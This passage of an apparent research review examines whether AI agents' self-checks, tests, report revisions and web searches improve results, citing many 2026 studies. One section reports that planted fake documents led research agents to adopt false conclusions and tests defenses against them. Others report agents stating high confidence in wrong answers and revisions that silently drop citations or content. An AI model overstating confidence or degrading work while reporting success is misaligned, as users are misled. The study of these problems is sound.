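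These results are compatible with large gains on Terminal-Bench. A model can often fix a bug in existing code by reading the bug report and the relevant file, and more than half of the two commercial agents' attempts needed only one edit. But a command-line task may depend on facts the agent can learn only by running something, such as whether a program compiles with the installed version of a library. The models may also have seen solutions to SWE-bench tasks during training. OpenCode's model predates SWE-bench Verified and also showed no benefit from running code, but it solved so few tasks that a small benefit would have been hard to detect.

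Lin and colleagues suggest that crowding explains two of their results. OpenCode, whose model had a window of about 65,000 tokens, did best when the prompt set a limit of one test run, solving 31 tasks compared with 20 when runs were unlimited. With unlimited runs, it often finished without producing a patch, which the researchers attribute to test output filling the context. But OpenCode largely ignored the limit. It attempted about 12 test runs per task with the limit and about 11 without it, and it used no fewer input tokens, so less testing can't explain the better result.

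The other result comes from 13 bugs that each required changes in at least four places. Claude Code fixed six without running code and three when it could run code without limit. Test output may have disrupted its reasoning about the whole program. But a difference of three bugs could easily be chance, and Codex fixed the same number under both conditions.

### Asking for more tests or fewer

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) varied the instructions agents were given rather than what they could run. It covers 5,000 runs on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 3,000 are public runs by six models, using a standard prompt that briefly recommends testing. Models with similar success rates differed widely in how often they wrote tests. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new test files in 83.6% of its runs and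 solved 74.4% of the tasks, while GPT-5.2 wrote them in 2.4% and solved 71.8%.

In the other 2,000 runs, the researchers asked two models that wrote fewer test files to write at least one, and told two models that often wrote test files not to write any.

| Model | New instruction | Solved before | Solved after | Newly solved | No longer solved | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
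| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | 27 | 27 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | 17 | 22 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 317 | 304 | 43 | 56 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 300 | 291 | 48 | 57 | −32.9% |

The number of solved tasks changed by 0 to 13 out of 500, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Resource use changed substantially for every model except Gemini, which began writing test files on only 36.8% of the tasks.

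GPT-5.2's total did not change because 27 gains offset 27 losses. The new tests may not have caused all of these changes, because the researchers ran each model only once per task under each prompt, and some results would change between two runs with the same prompt. Repeating the original condition would have shown how many.

Writing tests may still help. The two models told to write no tests both solved fewer tasks, a combined drop of 22 in 1,000 attempts. For Kimi, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, and Chen and colleagues say they have not established that working without new tests is equally effective. The agents could also still run the project's existing tests or try out code at the command line, so the experiment measures the value of writing new test files, not of checking in general.

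### Why a wrong solution passes

An agent's own tests often pass on patches that fail the official evaluation. In the runs that Lin and colleagues examined, both commercial agents usually tested the patches that later failed. At least one of the agent's tests had passed in 81% of these cases for Claude Code and in all of them for Codex. The 81% is approximate because the paper's totals for Claude Code's failures differ between tables. OpenCode's weaker model, by contrast, tested its work in about half of its failures, and a test passed in only 11% of those.

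One reason is that the agent writes its test with the same understanding of the task as it had when writing the program. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examines 249 failed submissions by agents writing code for finite element analysis, a method of calculating stresses in structures. In 71 of them, or 28.5%, the program and the calculation used to check it shared an error or an untested assumption. In another 15, the agent changed the program after testing it and didn't retest it. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna passed its tests on one problem and then changed how the program updated permanent deformation.

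Many tests also print values and leave the model to judge whether they are correct, instead of using assertions, which make a test fail automatically if a condition is false. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of about 20 print commands and five assertions in its test files for solved tasks. The other four models they analyzed also wrote more print commands than assertions. Printed values can help an agent understand a program, but they add text to the context even when the agent learns nothing from them.

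### Naming a better technique

If weak tests are the problem, asking for a stronger kind of test might help. In September 2026, the programmer Dan Luu published a large comparison of such instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol had to write a complete implementation of Zstd, a file compression format, in the programming language Rust. Luu tried 26 prompts, most of which named a testing technique or tool, and four longer instruction files known as skills. Luu ran each condition 160 times, half at medium reasoning effort and half at a very high setting. The score was the share of runs that passed every hidden test.

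Giving no extra instruction ranked above 21 of the other 29 conditions, although Luu warns against reading much into the exact order. The joke instruction "Make no mistakes" scored slightly higher but didn't noticeably change what the agents did, so differences of that size are probably due to chance.

Agents that received no extra instruction still wrote and ran ordinary tests, so the comparison shows that naming a technique in the instructions rarely improved on the checks they already made. It doesn't show that they would have done as well without checking.

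The agents mostly used the techniques superficially. For example, differential testing means giving the same input to independently written programs and comparing the results, but none of the 160 runs produced two full implementations. Most compared something smaller, and where the comparison might have caught an error, the agent wrote the same mistake into both versions. Agents told to use Verus, a tool for proving that code meets a specification, proved general facts about the format but never verified their own code. Some of their proofs only restated their assumptions.

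Fuzzing, which feeds a program random input, had a similar problem. Random bytes are almost never a valid compressed file, so the tests kept running the code that rejects bad input. The agents generated random input with a realistic structure in only ten of the 160 runs, and five of those runs found real bugs.

More tests didn't make up for poor ones. When Luu told agents to use Rust's built-in test framework, they wrote twice as many tests at medium effort, but correctness didn't improve. A common bug was reading a sequence of bits in the wrong direction. Agents often tested for it with a palindromic sequence, which reads the same in both directions, so the faulty program passed.

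In the conditions that bear on crowding, the amount of added text was a poor guide to the result. The skill for Hegel, a testing library, loaded more than 20,000 tokens of instructions, which the agent reread throughout the run. Costs rose by 26% at medium effort and 41% at very high effort, and correctness was slightly lower than when Luu only named the library, though the difference could be chance. Kani, a tool for checking Rust programs, also produced long output that the agent read repeatedly, yet that condition scored higher than the one with no extra instruction.

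The best score came from a short skill that Luu wrote in about two minutes. It told the agent to identify likely mistakes before writing the code and to choose test inputs that would give different results under right and wrong interpretations. The agents identified the risky parts well, but some still chose palindromic tests. The experiment covers one model and one unusually well-specified task, so the ranking may not hold for other models or tasks.

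*Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) tests a similar idea on agents that make changes in software applications. Before the agent carries out an action, the paper's system, BlackSwan, lists the ways the action could be wrong and then, without changing the list, looks for evidence of each fault. An earlier system, ACCORD, approves an action unless it confirms a violation. BlackSwan left 16.1 required changes undone per 100 tasks, compared with 24.9 for ACCORD, and made fewer wrong changes. In 53.1% of ACCORD's failures, none of its checks covered the application that contained the fault, compared with 11.3% for BlackSwan.

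The timing of a check may matter too. In *Vestrum*, an automated search for better agent designs tried adding a reviewer that re-examined every finished answer. The reviewer corrected five answers and spoiled nine on questions about records of agents' runs, and corrected two and spoiled six on questions about long conversations. The checks that the search kept all came earlier, before the agent stored an intermediate result or made its first change to a file. These counts are small and come from the tasks used to develop the designs, but they fit the evidence that errors accumulate over dependent steps.

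### Checks that only confirm

Models also check themselves without running anything, by rechecking calculations as they reason. Long, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5 label each recheck in four models' reasoning on competition math problems (*Self-Verification Dilemma*). Between 85% and 95% of the rechecks only confirmed the earlier result. GPT-5's labels agreed with a human expert's on 88.7% of a sample of 1,000 steps.

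A high confirmation rate doesn't by itself mean the checks are wasted. If nine out of ten intermediate results are right, a perfect checker will confirm nine out of ten. The 85% to 95% of rechecks that confirmed a result also include some that confirmed a wrong one, and catching those errors requires better checks rather than fewer.

The researchers then tested what happens without the rechecks. When a small classifier detected a sentence that began a recheck, the software inserted a sentence telling the model that the result needed no further checking and that it should continue. Blocking every recheck the classifier identified shortened the reasoning of three models by 11% to 13% on average and lowered their accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points. If the rechecks had mainly crowded the context, removing them should have raised accuracy. However, the reasoning averaged only about 8,000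 to 11,000 tokens, and the inserted sentence also told the model that its result was right, which could itself have lowered accuracy.

Long and colleagues also tried blocking only the rechecks that seemed unlikely to help. The software compared each recheck with 10,000 labeled examples from earlier problems and blocked it if more than 80% of the 30 most similar examples had been unnecessary. This shortened the reasoning by about 8% to 9%. Average accuracy rose by about half a point for two models and fell by 0.9 points for the third. These changes are small, so the safest conclusion is that selective blocking saved some tokens with little or no loss of accuracy.

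A check that rarely changes anything can still be valuable when one error would make the whole answer wrong. In the earlier example, twenty dependent steps that are each 99% reliable give a right answer about 82% of the time. If the model rechecks every step, corrects half of its errors and introduces no new ones, each step becomes 99.5% reliable and the answer is right about 90% of the time. Only one recheck in 200 changes anything, but the rechecks prevent almost half of the wrong answers.

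The same reasoning applies to a single look-up. Suppose the lighthouse agent's figure for the number of keepers is right in 95% of drafts, and its check corrects half of the wrong figures but makes 0.5% of the right ones wrong. The check leaves the figure unchanged about 97% of the time and raises its accuracy by about two percentage points. That gain may easily justify using 7,000 tokens if someone is going to publish the number. But if those tokens raise the agent's risk of getting the date or the cause wrong by more than two points, the answer as a whole would be better without the check.

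## What revision after a check does to a good answer

When an answer is a single number, revision either keeps the number or replaces it. But a report may contain dozens of claims, each with its own source, and an agent that corrects one of them often rewrites the whole text. In the process, it can drop a sentence, alter a figure it had copied correctly, or leave out the link to a source.

The break-even formula also applies to the claims in a single report, where a few new errors can outweigh a correction. Suppose a report makes 50 claims, 49 of them right, and a check finds the wrong one. The revision can fix only that claim, so it does net harm if it spoils more than one of the other 49, which is a break rate above about 2%.

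### Five research agents revising their reports

In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured break rates far above that. They released their test suite, Mr Dre, in January 2026 and updated the paper in November. They tested five agents that search the web and write long, cited reports: OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, LangChain's Open Deep Research (running on small GPT-4.1 models), Tongyi DeepResearch and DR Tulu. The 266 questions came from three datasets, ResearchRubrics, Dr. Bench and ResearcherBench. For each question, experts had listed the points a good report should cover, an average of 13 to 26 per question, depending on the dataset.

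Coverage is the weighted share of those points that a report includes, with half credit for partial treatment. Citation faithfulness is the share of cited claims that their sources support. The break rate is the share of points at least partly covered in the first report that scored lower after revision. GPT-4.1-mini did the grading. Two of the researchers reviewed 60 of its judgments on points it had recorded as lost and agreed with about 96%.

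The agents received one of three requests: to add or correct a particular point, to change the formatting, or "Please reflect on your current report and revise it." They made over 90% of the requested content changes and between 85.5% and 98.5% of the formatting changes. But their break rates, averaged over the three requests, ranged from 16% for DR Tulu to 28% for Sonar.

Even when asked only for formatting changes, which should have left the content alone, the agents dropped an average of 21% of the points they had covered. When one user asked for more varied sentence lengths in an article about the software company Palantir, the agent's revision left out the last paragraph of the company's history. When another user asked for more detail about an AI model, the agent added it but cut the list of sources from 34 to 20 and removed the in-text citations.

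### When the only instruction is to reflect

The request to reflect is closest to self-checking because the agent has to find the faults itself. The table shows the lowest and highest changes across the three datasets, in percentage points, and the average break rate.

| Agent | Change in coverage | Change in citation faithfulness | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −3.9 to −0.8 | −10.3 to −2.4 | 14.9% |
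| Sonar | −7.3 to −5.2 | −67.4 to −55.6 | 20.5% |
| LangChain | +3.2 to +3.8 | −8.5 to −3.3 | 8.5% |
| Tongyi | −0.7 to +0.2 | not measured | 9.9% |
| DR Tulu | −0.7 to −0.1 | −5.7 to −2.6 | 11.4% |

Reflection caused a statistically significant drop in coverage only for OpenAI and Sonar, and it improved coverage for LangChain's agent. But citation faithfulness fell on every dataset for all four agents that cite sources. DR Tulu's coverage hardly changed, even though its revised reports handled 11.4% of the points it had covered less well, so it must have gained about as much elsewhere.

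Sonar's collapse came mostly from missing citations. After the request to reflect, 68% of its reports had none. The average number of claims in a report fell from 153 to 123, while the number with a citation fell from 126 to about 25. A claim that has lost its citation may still be true, but the reader can no longer easily check it. LangChain's agent had a milder version of the problem. Its revised reports made about eleven more claims on average, but the number supported by a cited source rose by only about two.

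### Why rewriting does damage, and two attempts to prevent it

Chen and colleagues suggest that specific requests lead agents to edit more aggressively and disturb unrelated content. The break rate averaged 31% when the request named a missing point and 13% when it only asked for reflection. They also note that developers optimize these agents for long series of tool calls and reasoning, not for localized editing. But they acknowledge that the causes are not fully understood, and their first suggestion is hard to reconcile with their finding that agents broke less of the existing content when a request named several missing points instead of one.

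The researchers tried two remedies on 75 questions. In the first, GPT-4.1 turned the user's request into a plan of local edits, with an instruction not to rewrite the rest. In the second, a separate model with web search, Qwen3-30B, made the revision instead of the research agent. These are the results when the request named one missing point:

| Agent and method | Break rate | Change in coverage | Change in citation faithfulness |
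|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, request alone | 29.6% | −3.7 | −22.2 |
| OpenAI, edit plan | 16.1% | +2.2 | −26.3 |
| OpenAI, separate reviser | 10.7% | +5.1 | −30.4 |
| DR Tulu, request alone | 25.6% | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| DR Tulu, edit plan | 14.1% | +3.4 | +1.3 |
| DR Tulu, separate reviser | 9.5% | +5.8 | −8.4 |

Both remedies preserved much more of the content, and the separate reviser cut the break rate by more than half. But the reviser made the citations worse for both agents, perhaps because it had not done the original research and could not tell which source belonged to which claim. The gains were small for formatting requests, where break rates stayed between 12% and 17%. Chen and colleagues conclude that a real solution will probably require changes to how developers train the agents or to the software around them. They didn't test either remedy with the request to reflect, so we don't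 know whether an edit plan would help an agent that has to find its own faults.

Mr Dre has other limits as evidence about checking. Its agents run on models from 2025, and a trial of OpenAI's stronger o3 version covered only ten questions. In that trial, reflection broke 4.6% of the covered points, but citation faithfulness still fell by 21.7 points. The agents were also told to revise, not to verify facts, so they had a reason to change text even if they found nothing wrong. Two reports written independently by the same agent would probably cover somewhat different points, so part of the break rate may be variation between drafts. A control group of fresh reports would measure that variation.

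The test also doesn't isolate the effect of context length. Sonar's reports averaged about 9,500 tokens, roughly twice the length of the others, and it lost the most. That fits the crowding explanation, but Sonar also differs from the other agents in many ways. The gap between specific requests and reflection is harder to explain by crowding, because the agent starts each revision with the same report and a request of a sentence or two.

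### Repeated edits without a growing history

An experiment on document editing separates these causes better. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models real work documents from 52 fields, such as accounting ledgers and music notation. Each task was paired with one that reversed it. For example, a model might split a ledger into separate files by category, then merge the files back in date order. A perfect editor would recover the original document, so any difference is damage. The researchers ran ten of these round trips in a row and started a new session for every edit, so no history built up in the context.

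The three best models lost an average of 25% of the content over ten round trips. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7 points in the first round trip and 28.5 points across all ten. The history didn't grow between round trips, so a growing history can't explain the decline. Most of the damage came from occasional large failures rather than a steady accumulation of small ones. Round trips that lost at least ten points accounted for about 80% of it. Weaker models mainly deleted material, while the best models mainly altered it. An altered figure is probably harder for a user to notice than a missing paragraph.

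The sessions included 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents that the edit didn't require, much like the leftover pages in a checking record. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score from 94.3% to 94.7% after one round trip, and from 71.5% to 77.8% after ten. The related text therefore did some harm, as the crowding explanation predicts, but little over one round trip. More than three-quarters of the loss over ten round trips remained after the related text was removed.

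Longer documents also lost more. GPT-5.4 kept 91.4% of the content of 1,000-token documents over ten round trips, but only 59.9% of 10,000-token ones. This isn't purely an effect of context length, because a model editing a longer document also has more text to reproduce. Most of the tasks required reorganizing the whole document, which is more demanding than correcting a fact. Laban and colleagues found that tasks involving local changes were easier.

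### What deleting doubtful claims costs

An agent that can't find support for a claim may delete it. Suppose the lighthouse user had asked for a full report, and the draft made 20 claims, 17 of them true. The agent deletes four claims that it couldn't confirm, two false and two true.

| | Claims | True claims | Precision (share of claims that are true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 20 | 17 | 85% |
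| After deleting four claims | 16 | 15 | 94% |
| If the agent had corrected the two false claims and kept the two true ones | 20 | 19 | 95% |

Deletion makes the report more precise but removes 12% of its correct information. The much better result in the last row has nearly the same precision but four more true claims. The harm also depends on which claims are deleted. If one of them was the reason the keepers left, the report no longer answers the question.

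Failing to find support for a claim is weak evidence that it is false. *Beyond Precision* (2026) compared the claims in long answers with retrieved evidence and found that unsupported claims were more common than directly contradicted ones. An agent that deletes every unsupported claim will therefore remove many that no source has shown to be wrong.

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, measured the trade-off in a search agent running on GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model. The agent made up to three searches and wrote an answer, which the model then split into separate claims. The software scored each claim by its similarity to the retrieved passages and deleted claims that scored below a threshold. Rehman and Yeh set the threshold using answers whose claims the model had already labeled as supported or unsupported. With a target of 90%, for example, about 90%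 of the filtered answers should contain no unsupported claims. They tested the agent on 60 questions from each of three sets, including HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries.

| Target | HotpotQA: claims kept | HotpotQA: kept claims with support | Natural Questions: claims kept | Natural Questions: kept claims with support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 87.7% | 100% | 76.4% |
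| 80% | 92.6% | 88.6% | 63.0% | 86.8% |
| 90% | 62.3% | 93.3% | 36.0% | 89.0% |
| 95% | 23.6% | 97.1% | 10.7% | 90.2% |

On Natural Questions, the first step was worth considering because it raised the supported share by ten points, though it removed 37% of the claims. Tightening the target from 80% to 95% then removed most of the remaining claims and raised the supported share by only another 3.4 points. At the strictest setting, 83% of those answers were empty. The measure behind the target counts an empty answer as fully supported, so a system can meet a high target by leaving most answers empty. Resemblance to a passage is a crude test of truth, so an agent that reads the sources and judges whether they support each claim might lose less of the answer.

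Other measures show this loss. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded the share of true claims that survived filtering and whether what remained was enough to answer the question. At high factuality targets, few true claims survived, whichever scoring method they used. Filtering also became less reliable when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, which the scoring methods could not reliably distinguish from true ones.

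Making a doubtful claim less specific is often better than deleting it. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) had a model split its answer into claims and assign a confidence level to each. For every claim below a chosen level, the model wrote a series of vaguer versions, and the software kept the most specific one that reached that level, or deleted the claim if none did. For example, an exact date of birth might become a year.

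To compare this with deletion, the researchers needed a measure of how much information a claim carries. They used

I(c) = 1 − log|E_c| / log|E|,

where E is the set of all things of the relevant type, such as people, and E_c is the set of those that fit the claim. By their counts from the database Wikidata, "born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. The vaguer claim keeps about 70% of the information, whereas deletion keeps none.

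Across five models, making claims vaguer led to fewer errors than deleting them when both methods retained the same amount of information. A summary measure of the error rate was 21% lower on biographies and 13% lower on a wider range of topics. Asking the model to revise its whole answer by removing or softening whatever it doubted also did worse than making claims vaguer, with error rates 11 percentage points higher on biographies and 4 points higher on the other topics for the same information retained. But a vaguer claim may still be useless to the reader, as "several" would be to the lighthouse user, who wanted the number of keepers in 1950.

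The trade-off between precision and detail can change with training. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) trained a model with a reward for both factuality and relevance, and its precision rose by 23.1 points while its answers became 23% more detailed. Without the reward for relevance, a model can inflate both scores by adding statements that are true but too general to help. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by contrast, training against errors often made answers too brief to be informative.

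### Correcting one claim or rewriting the text

If most of the damage comes from rewriting text that was already right, an agent could change only the faulty claim. *MemMend* (Shi and Li, 2026) describes an editor that works this way for agents that answer questions from records of past conversations or tasks. The editor can leave an answer alone or replace up to three passages, with the rest unchanged. The software rejects a replacement unless the old passage appears exactly once in the answer and the cited source exists.

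One study compared several kinds of revision on 451 questions about records of earlier tasks. It used GPT-5.6 Sol and gave every method the same evidence. Simple rules selected answers that looked doubtful, such as refusals and answers to questions that ask for a list.

| Method | Right answers | Revision calls |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 183 | 0 |
| Local edits to doubtful answers | 186 | 57 |
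| Local edits to any answer | 185 | 451 |
| Full rewrites of doubtful answers | 184 | 58 |
| General revision of every answer | 152 | 451 |

General revision fixed three wrong answers (a fix rate of 1%) and broke 34 right ones (a break rate of 19%). When the local editor reviewed all 451 answers, the total number of right answers rose slightly, so the harm didn't come from reviewing too many answers. But the table doesn't show that local edits are better than rewrites under equal conditions. The two methods applied to doubtful answers differed by only two questions, and Shi and Li didn't test rewriting every answer under the same safeguards.

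A larger test, on 1,986 questions about conversations, compared local edits and full rewrites more closely. Both methods used the same evidence on the same 886 doubtful answers, and both required the model to identify an actual gap before changing anything. Local edits scored 0.8 points higher on overlap with the wording of the reference answers, but there was no clear difference in the quality ratings a model gave them. For answers this short, requiring the model to identify a specific gap may matter more than limiting the size of the edit. Limiting the size is probably more valuable for a long report, which has more correct text to lose.

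Unnecessary rewriting can be measured exactly in code. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) put one or two small faults into each of 400 short working programs, so they knew the smallest possible repair. Half of the repairs required changing only one token. Leading models often fixed the fault but rewrote much more than they needed to. In one case that needed a one-line change, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. The program passed all its tests, so a benchmark that counts only passing tests would not have detected the unnecessary changes.

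Asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced excess changes by about a third, averaged over 50 combinations of model and settings. It also raised the share of programs that passed their tests by 2.3 points. More reasoning reduced unnecessary edits in some models and increased them in others. Zhu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a model to make smaller edits, and it continued to do so on kinds of fault it had not seen in training. The edit plan in Mr Dre also helped preserve content, but it did not consistently preserve citations, which a model can lose without changing a fact.

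Many coding agents already make local edits. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding systems, Claude Code changes a file by replacing a passage that must match exactly and appear only once, and Mistral Vibe adopted the same rule. Giving a model tools does not always lead it to edit locally. When Laban and colleagues let GPT-5.4 edit documents with tools for reading and writing files and running code, it often wrote out files in full, and it scored 68.3% after ten round trips, compared with 71.5% without tools. However, their software was basic, and their tasks often called for reorganizing a whole document.

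Local edits are a poor choice when an error runs through the whole answer. *Detect, Remask, Repair* (2026) studied summaries that had become outdated as news developed. Local repair worked best for figures and changes of status, but writing a new summary worked best overall because later evidence often changed the whole account. Shi and Li found a similar limit in a test of 200 questions about fictional people's conversations. Their restricted editor scored 22.0% for completeness, while repeated revision without the restrictions scored 30.5%.

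How much of the lighthouse answer the agent should edit depends on what the check finds. If the draft gives the number of keepers for 1960 instead of 1950, the agent can replace one figure and its source. If the pages turn out to describe a different coast, the date, the number and the cause may all be wrong, and the agent should start the answer again. Even a single correction can require a second edit, for example if another sentence says that half of the keepers left the following year. When the check's verdict is wrong, a limit on edits can confine the damage to the claim the agent checked.

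## What extra searching does to accuracy and confidence

A look-up can introduce an error into the draft, because the pages it returns may be wrong, outdated or about something else. Whether the agent detects the error depends partly on the kind of feedback the tool gives.

If the agent's code contains a fault, the computer often stops and prints an error message, which signals that something needs fixing. A failed search usually gives no such signal, because a search engine almost always returns a list of pages, whether or not any of them answers the query. When the lighthouse agent searches for the number of keepers in 1950, it may get ten pages about lighthouse keepers, none of which covers that year.

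### Questions that have no answer

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) had nine models answer 1,188 questions, both with and without a tool that searched Wikipedia. Half the questions were unanswerable even with search, because they asked about something unknown, rested on a false premise or left out essential information. "What is the capital of Georgia?", for example, could refer to the country or the US state. The right response to such a question is to abstain, which could mean admitting that the answer is unknown, correcting the premise or asking for clarification. The other half were answerable questions of similar length and subject matter.

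With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but correct abstention on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. In one case, GPT-4o-mini was asked to name two dragons that a cotton rat can eat. Without search, it pointed out that dragons are mythical. After one search, it named two lizards, the Australian and Chinese water dragons, and said that they eat small rodents.

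One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for most of the drop in abstention. Its abstention rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%, while the rates of the other eight models fell by about 2.5 points on average. Even with Hermes3-3B included, search would raise overall accuracy as long as fewer than about two-thirds of the questions were unanswerable, assuming all mistakes are equally bad. The lighthouse agent could still answer when it should abstain if no record explains why the keepers left. A search for the cause would return plausible reasons from other coasts, and the agent might adopt one.

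Xie and colleagues also measured what each correct response costs:

tokens per correct response = Σ(output tokens + 0.25 × input tokens + 500 × searches) / number of correct responses

The measure divides the total cost of all questions, including those the model got wrong, by the number of correct responses. A correct abstention counts as a correct response. The weights, which reflect typical prices, are one unit per output token, a quarter of a unit per input token and 500 units per search. Suppose a model answers two questions, using 200 output tokens, 1,600 input tokens and one search for each. Each question costs 200 + 400 + 500 = 1,100 units, so if only one response is correct, the result is 2,200. For the nine models, search doubled the average from 382 to 765. The measure can rise while accuracy improves, so an increase doesn't show that searching made the answers worse.

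In a test of one model, o4-mini, accuracy over all the questions was 57.4% without search, 60.85% with a limit of three searches and 60.05% with a limit of 19. Raising the limit from three to 19 did not improve accuracy, but it nearly doubled the cost per correct response, from 4,661 to 9,120.

The quality of the source affected cost much more than accuracy. These are averages for six of the models:

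| Source searched | Accuracy on answerable questions | Correct abstention | Tokens per correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 2025 | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Wikipedia, 2018 | 71.1% | 47.9% | 900 |
| General web text without Wikipedia | 70.1% | 50.1% | 2,607 |
| Live web search | 72.3% | 46.5% | 902 |

Models given the general web text kept searching, and each correct response cost 3.6 times as much as with current Wikipedia, though accuracy was only 1.3 points lower. Live web search produced the most correct answers and the fewest correct abstentions.

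Abstention depended heavily on what the retrieved passages contained. When the passages only suggested answers to an unanswerable question, the six models abstained correctly 16% to 20% of the time. When the passages only indicated that the question had no good answer, the models abstained correctly 89% to 99% of the time. This may be partly because questions with such warnings are easier to recognize as unanswerable. Warnings made up only 13% to 22% of the documents that the models retrieved for unanswerable questions. Telling the models in the prompt that a question might have no answer raised correct abstention by ten points, lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points and cut the cost per correct response by about a quarter.

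### Confidence after a search

A model that has searched may also become more certain of a wrong answer. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared search with a tool for running code. The study tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, in three conditions: without tools, with a prompt that offered a tool, and after training to use the tool. The table shows the average confidence the model stated on questions it got wrong in all three conditions. AIME and MATH-500 are sets of math problems.

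| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool offered | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the different feedback the two tools give. They suggest that the model treats the act of searching as due diligence, and takes passages as support when they merely share words with the question.

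The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly. The model used search only on factual questions and code only on math, so the kind of question could explain part of the difference. Even with code, the model remained at least 86% confident in its wrong answers.

Better search results can reduce overconfidence by making more answers right. On 1,000 short factual questions, a trained version of the same model was right 34.8% of the time with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and 76.2% with a commercial web search. An agent that always stated 95% confidence would be overconfident by about 60 percentage points in the first case and 19 in the second. Whether search helps also depends on the subject. *TimeSeek* (2026) found that search helped AI forecasters on economics and sports, but was often neutral or harmful on politics and on science and technology.

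Larger models are also overconfident about code when they can't run it. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), models estimated the chance that a finished coding attempt was right. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73% when 35% of the attempts were right, and Claude Opus 4.5's averaged 61% when 27% were right. When estimating, the models could read the files but not run the tests, so they lacked feedback from running code, which may be what restrains confidence.

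### One misleading page

Overconfidence is more dangerous when the retrieved text is false. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) added invented documents to the search results of agents writing long reports on 100 research tasks. The documents for each task supported one false conclusion. For one task, the documents described a nonexistent chemistry-software feature that supposedly solved a known modeling problem. The researchers tested two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models.

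Without the invented documents, no report adopted the false conclusion. The rate was 54.7% with one document, 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five, so documents after the first added little. Google's Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in only 27% of reports with one document, but in 54% with three. These documents resembled research papers from prestigious institutions. When the researchers presented the same claims as social media posts, the open-source agents adopted them in 37.5% of reports, so ordinary web pages may be less persuasive.

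Timing had a larger effect than the number of documents. Adoption averaged 40.5% when the documents appeared in the first search and 85.5% when they appeared in the last search before the agent wrote its report. An agent that reads a false page early may find evidence against it in later searches. It can't do so if it reads the page in a final search just before writing, which is when many agents check their answers.

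The researchers asked five models to verify each document separately, using web searches, and kept only the documents that all five rejected. The five included the three models that ran the open-source agents, so the same model can reject a claim when verifying it is the whole task and accept it during a long research run. This supports the net-benefit explanation, since the more focused check gave a better verdict. However, the screening isn't a fair measure of how often models detect falsehoods, because any document that a model accepted was discarded.

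Zhu and colleagues tried two defenses with DeerFlow. The first was an instruction, before the research began, to treat retrieved information as unverified and to base important claims on primary or independent sources. The second was a repair step after the report was finished, in which another agent running on the same model identified the important claims and searched for evidence on each. It kept supported claims, corrected contradicted ones, and qualified or removed the rest.

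| Defense | Lowest adoption rate among the three models | Rate for Intern-S1-Pro, the most vulnerable model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 76% |
| Instruction before research | 37% | 57% |
| Claim-by-claim repair | 20% | 58% |
| Both | 15% | 62% |

Both defenses helped, and repair worked much better for some models than for others. Using both was best for two models but slightly worse than either alone for Intern-S1-Pro. The difference is only four or five reports out of 100, so it could be chance. The repair agent also searched the same sources, including the invented documents, so it may have found new support there for the false conclusion.

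The comparison measures only how often reports adopted the false conclusion, not how many true statements the repair step removed or how many tokens the defenses used.

### When the tool itself is wrong

The strongest evidence for requiring checks comes from a small experiment. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) gave two Claude models 31 math problems and secretly replaced one tool result in each run with a plausible wrong one. Under one rule, the software returned the model's first answer and told the model to check its reasoning and tool use before submitting again. Under two other rules, the model could choose to call a verifier. The table includes only runs in which the model received the false result and submitted a gradable answer.

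| Checking rule | Claude Haiku 4.5, right answers | Claude Sonnet 5, right answers | Runs in which either model checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added check | 21 of 29 (72.4%) | 22 of 27 (81.5%) | not given |
| Required reflection | 28 of 28 (100%) | 27 of 27 (100%) | 50 of 55 |
| Optional review by a fresh copy | 23 of 29 (79.3%) | 20 of 25 (80.0%) | 37 of 54 |
| Optional check by another method | 23 of 29 (79.3%) | 22 of 26 (84.6%) | 41 of 55 |

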